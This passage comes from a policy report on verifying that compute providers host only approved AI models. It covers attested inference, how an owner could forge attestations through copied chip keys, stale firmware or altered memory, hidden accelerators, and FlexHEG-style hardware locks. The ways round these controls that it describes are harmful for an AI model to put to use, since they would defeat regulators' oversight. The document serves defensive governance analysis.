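1. The approving body publishes the hash of its test image and a commitment to the secret questions, and sets the pass mark.
2. The insurer fine-tunes M in the approved image and gets a lineage record for N.
3. The insurer registers an attempt and sends N to the test environment, which hashes N, runs the test and signs the score.
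4. The verifier confirms that the lineage record and the test report contain the same hash for N, that the test version is current and that N has passed.
5. The verifier signs an approval for that hash, and the loader on server 12 accepts N.

If N fails or has no lineage record, the approving body's staff review it. They would also review any model that had used a large amount of additional training compute, because a fixed set of questions may not cover abilities that M never had. The compute threshold is useful for this narrower purpose, and the verifier could calculate the compute used if the fine-tuning program recorded the number of tokens. The verifier should add up the compute along the whole chain, because otherwise a customer could stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones.

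The insurer may not get its answer the same afternoon. Suppose the test requires the model to write 2 million tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the prototype, the enclave would take more than 12 days and cost about $116. The unprotected GPU would take 2 hours 45 minutes and cost about $2.40. If a confidential GPU took five times as long as the unprotected one, it would need about 14 hours and cost about $12. N has almost nine times as many parameters, so it would need more hardware or more time, though the pool could split the questions among several machines.

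Splitting a model's file, by contrast, shouldn't require another test. If the pool also records a hash that depends only on the weights and not on their packaging, the verifier can transfer the old result to the new files. Quantization and merging do change the weights, so the pool should test the resulting models again. Merging the earlier rank-16 adapter into M takes about 200 billion operations, a ten-trillionth of the EU's threshold, but it can give M the full effect of the adapter's training.

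An adapter that stays in a separate file needs to be tested with its base model, at the scale the pool will use. The test report should therefore include the adapter's hash, the base model's hash and the scale. If the customer replaces the base model M with the developer's update M2, the adapter needs to be tested again, even though its file hasn't changed.

The approving body will sometimes discover that its questions missed a serious problem. It must then write a new test and decide what to do with the models that passed the old one. If the pool hosts 400 derived models of the prototype's size and each test takes 14 hours on a confidential GPU, retesting them all would take 5,600 GPU-hours, or nearly 12 days on 20 GPUs. The approving body could retest the most widely used models first and, if the problem was serious enough, immediately withdraw any model not yet retested.

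## Can a provider that owns the machines fake the evidence?

The insurer's lineage record, its model's test score and the loader's register all end up in a report signed by a chip in the provider's building.

Engineers developed confidential computing to protect a customer's data from the host's administrators, or from an intruder with their passwords. The host itself usually wants the protection to work, because customers pay for it. According to Gloria Z, the original designs concentrated on attacks through software. A rogue employee could still physically attack a chip, but security cameras and locked cages make that difficult. If the provider itself is the suspect, these are no obstacle, because it controls them.

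A large provider can also practise on spare servers identical to those in the pool and accept the loss of a few. It can begin before the pool opens, or wait years for somebody to publish a flaw it can use. It also needs less than a thief, who has to get the approved model M's weights out of a protected machine. A provider that wants to host the unapproved model U already has U and needs only a false statement that the verifier will accept.

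Running U on machines that never attest requires no forgery at all. Forgery matters for the machines that the verifier knows about.

### What the verifier relies on

Suppose the provider wants to run U on server 12 while the verifier believes that the server is under the approved loader's control.

| The verifier relies on | How it could fail | False claim that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's keys and certificates | Somebody copies a chip's key or gets a fake one certified | Server 12 started the approved loader, even if server 12 doesn't exist |
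| Current firmware | The verifier accepts a version with a known flaw | The approved loader is in control, although the provider has used the flaw to change it |
| Isolation of the processor and the GPU | The host can alter the VM's memory or the data going to the GPU | The weights that answer requests are the ones the loader hashed |
| Correct reference values | Somebody approves the hash of a loader that accepts any model | Server 12 refuses unapproved models |
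| A verifier independent of the provider | The provider runs the verifier | Any claim, about any server |

Gloria Z finds the chips' secret keys the hardest part to accept. A few companies, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, generate these keys and fuse them into their chips. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can get a new key certified, can in principle sign a valid report with any measurements, without having the chip.

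If the verifier accepts any genuine certificate without recording which chip it belongs to, the provider could use one copied key to fake evidence for all 1,000 servers. If inspectors have listed the chips' identities during a visit, the provider needs a separate key for each server it wants to fake. The list also lets the verifier reject identities invented by a corrupt chip maker, but it doesn't help if the maker kept copies of the keys in the real chips.

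Some providers make the security hardware themselves. Amazon, for example, signs the attestations of its own Nitro Enclaves, where Schnabl and colleagues tested their model. Relying on these attestations is reasonable for a customer who trusts Amazon as a company but not every Amazon administrator. A regulator that suspects the company itself would be relying on Amazon's own signature to check its claims.

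### Firmware that the provider would rather not update

Gloria Z argues that once a manufacturer patches a flaw in its security firmware, everyone should immediately treat servers still running the earlier version as insecure.

Rejecting a flawed version immediately is hard when the pool is in use, because updates take time. If a provider can update 50 servers a day, 1,000 servers take 20 days. A verifier that rejects the old version at once takes most of the pool offline. If it allows a month, servers that haven't been updated still have a published flaw, which their owner may want to exploit. A provider with ordinary customers has good reason to update quickly, but one that wants to cheat benefits from delay. The verifier could set a short deadline and treat reports from the old version as weaker evidence until then.

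Even after an update, earlier reports could be false, because the provider may have found the flaw long before the manufacturer did. If the flaw exposed a chip's key, the provider can keep using its copy after the update until the verifier stops accepting that key. Updates can't fix some weaknesses. In April 2026 Ansari passed on a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that some cryptographic methods are built into the hardware, so if one becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip.

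### Reading memory and changing it

Some isolation failures matter more to a regulator than others. If the provider can read a confidential VM's memory, it may be able to steal M's weights, which could be disastrous for M's developer. But M is still the model that is running, so the regulator hasn't accepted anything false. The regulator can be deceived if the provider can change the memory, or read a key that lets it sign reports or impersonate the VM.

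If a manufacturer describes a flaw as a leak of confidential data, the flaw may barely affect an approved list or may make it useless, depending on what leaks. An approving body would need someone who can tell the difference each time a manufacturer announces a flaw.

### Reference values and the verifier

The last two rows of the table involve no attack on a chip, and every signature can be genuine. When builds aren't reproducible, the approving body can keep an altered loader out of the reference values by having an outside service compile the source code and sign the result. Gloria Z mentions GitHub Actions, a commercial service that builds software from published code. The approving body then has to trust the service as well.

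In September 2026 Ansari judged that attested inference couldn't be a credible check if companies regulated themselves. An attestation needs an independent party to interpret it, but under self-regulation the companies being checked also set the standards. Ansari acknowledges that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could change this.

Independent parties can still be careless. Gloria Z writes that if she were an adversary, she would start by looking for complacency, such as updates nobody installed, compromised keys nobody revoked, or checks somebody replaced with empty ones. The Apple server that accepted a signature of zeros from Dittmar and colleagues may be an example of such complacency.

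### What the manufacturers promise

Researchers have published many attacks that break the privacy of inference in confidential VMs. Manufacturers could fix some of the underlying flaws, but they don't generally claim to defend against attackers with physical access. According to Ansari, the Confidential Computing Consortium usually considers sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Ansari also cites a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues on the security features of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia designed these features for clouds with many customers, and they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

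This limit makes sense for the product these companies sell, since a bank renting a confidential VM mostly worries about software attacks and rogue administrators. But a regulator that expects the same attestation to withstand tampering by the owner of the building is relying on protection the manufacturers haven't promised.

Petrie and colleagues have proposed a hardware design called FlexHEG for the harder case. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the chip's instructions and data. If somebody breaks in, the enclosure wipes its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think that high physical security could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms of this general kind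 would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If chip makers started now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

### How ready is attested inference?

Ansari has published two taxonomies that rate mechanisms like these. The April one covers 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it and enforcing limits. Ansari compared policy proposals with the engineering literature and rated each mechanism on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The rating for attesting workloads on AI chips to a standard fit for governance was "requires R&D", partly because confidential GPUs couldn't yet work together. Newer systems seem to have overcome that limit.

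The September taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Ansari started with 27 candidates and kept those that were distinct from one another and supported by both academic work and vendors' documentation. Attested inference received the second-best rating, "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two or three years of integration or scaling up.

The apparent progress since April is partly due to a change in the question, and the same machine could reasonably get both the April and September ratings. The April rating was for governance-grade security, and much of the discussion concerned training runs on hundreds of chips. In September, Ansari asked whether companies already sold the underlying technology and left resistance to cheating for a separate analysis.

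The September ratings are based on a survey of what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented as of 22 May 2026. Google sold confidential VMs and an attestation service but didn't document either as part of serving its Gemini models. Amazon had Nitro Enclaves but didn't offer them through Bedrock, its service for running models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Ansari concludes that vendors' product decisions, not missing technology, are holding back attested inference.

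The survey probably understates what is available. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure because it largely resells OpenAI's models, but Bicakci reports that Microsoft runs a confidential inference service there. The survey also omitted Apple's and Tinfoil's services. Ansari searched the documentation by keyword instead of reading it in full, and the Amazon evidence came from a single guide of about 4,800 pages.

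A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, rated seven of the 20 mechanisms without seeing Ansari's ratings. The two raters agreed on five, including attested inference, and the second rater was more cautious by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted the same. Neither number is precise with only seven items, and one more agreement would have raised the 0.74 to 0.87.

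### The rating against a state

The second rater checked only how ready the mechanisms were. Ansari alone judged how well each would work against 12 kinds of adversary, which took 240 separate ratings. The adversary most like a dishonest compute provider is the "deployer", the company or government that runs the model. These are some of the ratings against deployers with low, medium and high capability, where high means a state:

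| Mechanism | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| Signed records of a model's tool use | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| Limits on the rate of requests | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Filtering of a model's output | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

Seventeen of the 20 mechanisms were inadequate against the high-capability deployer, and the other three, at the top of this table, were partial. Most failed because they depend on a platform that applies its own filters and reports its own usage honestly, and a state can run the model on its own machines instead. Rate limits wouldn't help a pool much either, since the provider sets them on its own service.

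Some of the ratings are hard to interpret. Attested inference is rated higher against a medium-capability deployer than against a low-capability one, although anything that stops the more capable deployer should also stop the less capable one. Perhaps the lower rating reflects doubt that a small company could run the technology, in which case it doesn't measure resistance to cheating. Zero-knowledge proofs get the worst rating, "Inadequate", throughout, though they would be very hard for a dishonest deployer to forge. Ansari marked them down because nobody sells them for large models. "Inadequate" can therefore mean either that an adversary could defeat the mechanism or that the mechanism isn't available.

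By contrast, Ansari rated attested inference as if vendors had already built it into their inference services, so the table overstates what it offers a regulator today.

A different rater might well have rated some of the 240 entries differently, but the main finding doesn't depend on many of them. Ansari rates attested inference only "partial" against a state, chiefly because a state could compromise the manufacturer's keys or the attestation service, and nothing in a signed report would reveal that.

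### Does tampering have to be impossible?

Gloria Z wrote her June 2026 analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Her views are not necessarily MIRI's. She considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. Anyone can, at least in principle, rebuild open-source software and compare hashes, but nobody can do the same with a chip. If an auditor inspects the factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor.

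Ansari prefers open hardware as a remedy. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Outsiders can search an open design for flaws and back doors, though they can't easily confirm that the factory followed it. For the keys, she suggests requiring signatures from several parties, or deriving each chip's key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip, so that no manufacturer has to supply it. Arslan, whom Ansari cites, cautions that the latter technique's security and feasibility need more research.

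She doesn't think the problems are hopeless. Companies that sell private AI services already have to solve many of them, which pays for part of the work. But a company gains little from defending its product against a government, so she doesn't expect commercial demand to pay for all of it.

Two months earlier, Ansari had instead argued that a chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof. It is enough that cheating costs companies and well-funded criminals more than complying, and that tampering by states leaves evidence inspectors can find later. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines records of nuclear material with inspections, cameras and samples. Ansari is optimistic mainly because even a state would struggle to physically alter thousands of chips one at a time.

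Inspectors could then check a random sample of servers. Suppose a provider has tampered with ten of its 1,000 servers. If inspectors examine 50 at random, they have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. After four such visits, the chance is 87%. Examining 200 servers in one visit gives an 89% chance, but this falls to about 65% if the inspectors recognize tampering only half the time.

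Inspectors need short notice, seals and a register of serial numbers so that the provider can't swap altered servers for clean ones before the visit. The register also helps them detect copied keys. A provider could take a key from a chip, throw the chip away and sign false reports on another machine. Inspectors would find no altered chip, but they would notice that one on their register was missing. An attack that left no mark on the chip would defeat this approach.

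Tamper evidence works well against changes the provider makes after the chips arrive, but poorly against the danger Gloria Z emphasizes. A key copied at the factory leaves no trace in the data centre, and if every chip has the same back door, inspectors have no clean chip for comparison. Ansari accepts that supply-chain compromise is the more serious threat from a state. Whether inspection is enough therefore depends on whether the provider, or the government behind it, can influence the chip maker.

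### How much security for which provider?

A provider that wants to enforce its own rules needs protection mainly from its customers, intruders and its own mistakes. Ordinary commercial attestation suits this purpose if the firmware is up to date and a second team approves the reference values. Physical attacks by the owner aren't a concern, because the provider has no reason to fake evidence meant only for itself.

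A provider that might cheat for money requires more safeguards. Ansari expects commercial cheats to rely mostly on software, by altering firmware or exploiting mistakes in the checks, and thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can deal with much of this. A regulator should add an independent verifier, a register of individual chips, deadlines for updates and surprise inspections. Some cloud companies design their own chips and could do far more than Ansari's typical commercial cheat, so the regulator also has to ensure that the expected losses from cheating exceed the expected gains.

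Making cheating unprofitable may not be difficult. Suppose a provider with 1,000 servers hosts U on ten of them at twice the usual rate, so its extra income equals the usual income from ten servers. If it would lose a year's income from the other 990 servers when caught, a year of cheating is profitable only if the chance of detection is below about 1%. Inspecting even 50 servers gives a much higher chance than that. But the threat has to be believable, and a government might hesitate to shut down a provider that hospitals and banks depend on. Any employee who knows about the cheating could also report it.

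Neither the money nor the penalty matters much to a state that wants to run a forbidden model. Such a state may also have influence over a chip maker. Gloria Z thinks an international agreement probably couldn't rely only on manufacturers based in one country, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Apple's requirement of two independent manufacturers guards against a mistake or a dishonest employee at one of them, but not against a government that can give orders to both.

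An agreement between states could draw evidence from attestation, inspections and laboratory tests that take sample chips apart. Ansari describes an auditing scale by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring for deception. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

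## Can a pool show that no unapproved model runs elsewhere?

Even an unforgeable attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so showing that no unapproved model runs elsewhere requires evidence that doesn't depend on each machine taking part.

Suppose a provider owns 10,000 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), and 9,000 of them attest that they are under the approved loader's control. The other 1,000 could be:

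- spares or broken parts
- rented to customers who run their own code, such as weather simulations
- training models on servers that the pool keeps separate
- running the approved model M on servers that haven't joined the pool yet
- running the unapproved model U

If U is as large as M and each copy takes four accelerators, the 1,000 could run 250 copies.

### What ordinary records can rule out

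Suppose the provider declares that 300 of the 1,000 accelerators are spares, that a weather agency rents 400 of them, and that its own engineers train models on the remaining 300. A regulator could start with the provider's billing records. The records could confirm that the agency rented 400 accelerators all month, but not that it ran only weather simulations on them.

Ansari reports that software classifiers recognized AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. The classifiers also couldn't tell M from U if the two models had the same size and design, because both would use the chips in nearly the same way.

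The spares should be easier to check because they shouldn't draw any power. If a busy accelerator draws 700 watts, all 10,000 draw 7 megawatts. A regulator that can estimate the site's consumption only to within 2% could miss 140 kilowatts, enough to power 200 accelerators or run 50 copies of U. Separate meters on the racks that hold the spares would work much better, as long as inspectors had checked the wiring.

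All of this assumes the provider really has 10,000 accelerators. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction and checking their owners and locations. Chips sold before the register existed would be a problem. Baker and colleagues also suggest looking for hidden sites with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections, including visits during construction to check for concealed rooms. A provider could build a data centre underwater to avoid the satellites, but few companies know how to do this, and their employees could report it.

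| Evidence | What it can show about the 1,000 accelerators | What it can show about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | That they exist, who owns them and where they should be | Nothing |
| Billing and customer records | Who used them and for how long | Only what the customer declared |
| Power meters | Whether they are busy | At most, whether the work resembles AI |
| Network traffic volumes | Whether they work together or answer outside requests | At most, whether the work resembles training or inference |
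| Inspection | Whether they are in place and connected | Nothing by sight |
| Satellite images | Whether there is a large undeclared site | Nothing |
| Reports from staff | Potentially anything | The exact model, if somebody who knows it comes forward |

Of these sources, only an informant can identify U. The others can reduce the number of accelerators that might be running U, perhaps from 1,000 to 200, but to find out what those 200 are doing, a regulator needs evidence from inside the chips or from devices attached to them.

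### Certificates that a provider can't withhold

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates to catch an operator that shuts down the approved VM and starts different software. A workload certificate is a chip's signed record of how it produced a result. It might state that a certain model produced a certain answer from a certain prompt. Developers have already built a limited version of these certificates. However, a provider could delete an inconvenient certificate or never create it.

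The proposed remedy is permanent secure boot. Owners can often switch ordinary secure boot off. If they couldn't, the chip would always run firmware that writes certificates, whatever else it was doing. The process would go like this:

1. When the provider loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The firmware checks the declaration against the code and the way data moves through the chips, or records enough for somebody to check later.
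3. The firmware signs a certificate.
4. The verifier collects the certificates and confirms that none is missing.

Baker and colleagues describe several methods for the last step. The chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the firmware can change. If the count is 412 and the provider hands over 410 certificates, two are missing. The chip could instead keep the certificates in memory and prove that it hasn't lost power since the last check. It could also restrict its own functions until the verifier confirms that the certificates have arrived.

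Another method is to add up the computing time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 accelerators can supply 7.2 million hours of work. If the certificates account for 7 million, the provider has to explain the other 200,000, the monthly capacity of about 278 accelerators. This method would immediately expose the 1,000 silent accelerators if the verifier knew about them, but it would also flag a provider whose chips were merely idle.

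Making secure boot permanent is difficult. A firmware update could remove the option to disable it, but manufacturers that tried this on other devices left flaws that people exploited. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common physical attack in which somebody replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. An unprotected chip then accepts the false firmware. Baker and colleagues mention, as a safeguard, a hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, so the swap at least leaves a trace.

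The firmware also has to detect disguised models. A customer could scramble U's weights, label them as weather data and unscramble them inside the chip. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A provider could also connect altered chips to unaltered ones and run the forbidden part of a job on the altered chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check the others' certificates before working with them.

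Chips already in use may never be secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's 2024 count of 55 vulnerabilities found that year in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Chips that stop without permission

Certificates show what a known chip has done, but they don't help with a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A compliance-locked chip would not run work that breaks the rules. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which the verifier issues only after checking the certificates. A hidden data centre would receive no licences, so its chips would soon be useless.

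Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads the lock across the chip. Thousands of small blocks each hold an allowance that falls with every computation, and a new licence refills it. Ten thousand blocks with 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks would count operations without identifying the model, so the licence's value would depend on the verifier's other evidence about what the chip was running.

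A lock also works only on the chips that have one. Somebody would have to monitor the factories to keep unlocked chips from leaving, and find the large clusters of older chips. The lock therefore doesn't replace the chip register and the inspections.

Because a verifier that issues licences could shut down a provider for other reasons, Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker version. The provider would issue licences to itself from a few designated chips, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from them. The verifier would know which chips were active but couldn't stop them.

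### A guarantee processor beside the chip

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is the proposal to seal a second processor in with each AI chip. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, presents it as a way for governments to be sure that nobody is breaking their rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version, in which the second processor is a "guarantee processor" with an open design that anyone could inspect.

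The guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work and could combine receipts from many devices. If three devices contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a result, the combined receipt could show the total of 9 or only that it was below 10. To show that it had not done forbidden work, a provider would present receipts for other work that add up to the full capacity of its data centres. In a pool, the guarantee processor could hash weights as they entered the enclosure, but scrambled weights would be as hard for it to recognize as they are for firmware.

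The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. Updates would be signed by whoever has authority over the rules, which could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. A chip could stop working if it went, say, three months without an update. Petrie and colleagues caution that the guarantee processor can't determine why somebody is running a computation. If a model is searching for security holes, the processor can't determine whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. An approved list avoids this problem because it restricts which models run, not what people use them for.

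FlexHEG is far from ready. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports about $4 million of funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype, both in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they estimated that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to build the hardware into their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne wrote this, older chips would stop being useful for frontier development between late 2028 and early 2033.

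For a limit on hosting, unprotected chips would matter for even longer than that estimate suggests, because an old chip that is too slow to train a leading model can still run U.

To save time, Petrie and Aarne propose adding the guarantee processor to existing servers, for example by replacing the card that connects an accelerator to the network. An owner could detach a retrofitted part more easily than one built into the chip, so the server would also need a sealed enclosure.

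### Other layers, and why small hosts escape them

Baker and colleagues don't expect any single method to be reliable. They propose six layers that could each verify an agreement separately, so that one can catch what another misses. The first consists of the security features in the chips. The other five are:

- Network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips or servers for comparison with the declared work. At 100 GB per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Encryption would also hide the contents unless the provider shared the keys.
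- Sensors for power, heat or electromagnetic signals. The verifier would repeat samples of the declared work on trusted chips and check whether it explains the readings.
- Whistleblower programmes, with regular private meetings and possibly rewards.
- Interviews with staff.
- National intelligence services.

These layers are meant to catch violations much larger than running U on four accelerators. Baker and colleagues expect small deployments to fall within the sensors' margin of error. They don't expect staff to be a reliable source either, because so few people need to be involved. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, but two or three engineers can download a published model and start serving it.

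Baker and colleagues think on-chip features and network taps might cover small deployments. But a tap between servers might miss U if its weights were already on the server's own disk, since only prompts and answers would then cross the network. They also think the staff-based layers could start with little preparation, while people could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The staff-based layers would therefore be ready soonest, but they are also the least likely to find a small host.

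### Would U simply move?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access may displace risk instead of reducing it, because people can still run openly available models elsewhere. Users would move to unofficial tools, foreign clouds and smuggled chips, where regulators would know less about them.

Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that amount would buy about 5,300 chips, enough to run more than 1,300 copies of a model the size of M. Free programs such as Ollama let people run compressed models on home computers. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned.

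This evidence makes displacement plausible, but it doesn't show how much displacement a limit on hosting would cause. The smuggling was a response to export controls on chips, and the survey was about public AI tools at work. Neither shows what customers do when a cloud provider refuses to host a particular model.

A pool might do more to prevent U from becoming a popular service than to prevent a small group from using it. Four accelerators at $30,000 each cost $120,000, not counting the rest of the server, which would deter many individuals but not a well-funded criminal group. Compressing U to 4 bits would reduce the cost. Serving millions of users from private hardware would be much more expensive and harder to hide.

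Gomes prefers to leave weights openly available and put the safeguards in the hardware that runs them, including FlexHEG and limits on how much work unattested machines can do. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues similarly that verification would let governments allow wider exports of chips and AI while keeping detailed control over their use. These safeguards would still apply to U on another host if that host used the new chips. Gomes accepts that older hardware and large-scale attestation are problems for the transition. Until governments solve them, the plan has the same gap as the pool, because U can still run on a machine with no safeguards.

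### Who would control the list?

Whoever keeps the approved list gains power as the lock covers more machines. An approving body could exclude a competitor's model, or one that answers questions a government dislikes, and the developer couldn't get around this by changing providers. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues in which China and the United States had 49 of the world's 101 public cloud regions with GPUs. If those two countries adopted the same list, developers elsewhere could lose access to almost half of these regions without any say in the decision.

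Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have significant potential for abuse. Their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no single state could use the rules for its own political aims.

That remedy works for rules that forbid something, but it can backfire with an approved list, where the pool refuses every model by default. If three states must all sign before a model joins the list, any one of them can block a rival's model by withholding its signature. To get the protection that Petrie and colleagues intend, the pool would have to exclude a model only if all three refused to sign. But then one careless or dishonest state could admit U everywhere by signing it.

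They also describe a version of FlexHEG that verifies but never blocks. They think it would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This version avoids a central off-switch, but it would make surveillance cheaper, and a government could still punish a provider for what the receipts revealed.

Dalrymple's original concept also included permanent limits on future rules, so that nobody could later add a rule requiring users to be reported to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely and write the underlying firmware almost perfectly on the first attempt.

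### Customers who want to run their own code

If a pool covered every accelerator, the weather agency would have nowhere to run its simulations. Certificates and receipts are less restrictive. The agency could run any code, but the chips would record what it ran, and somebody would have to confirm that the simulation wasn't actually an AI model. Confidential computing could keep the code secret during this check.

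Many proposals protect ordinary users by exempting small amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to thousands of chips partly for this reason, and Petrie and colleagues consider a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale users. Such exemptions would leave a gap in a limit on hosting, because a customer with four accelerators would be exempt and could still run U. To close it, a regulator would have to require records from almost everyone who rents or owns a suitable chip, including universities, small companies and people with a powerful computer at home.
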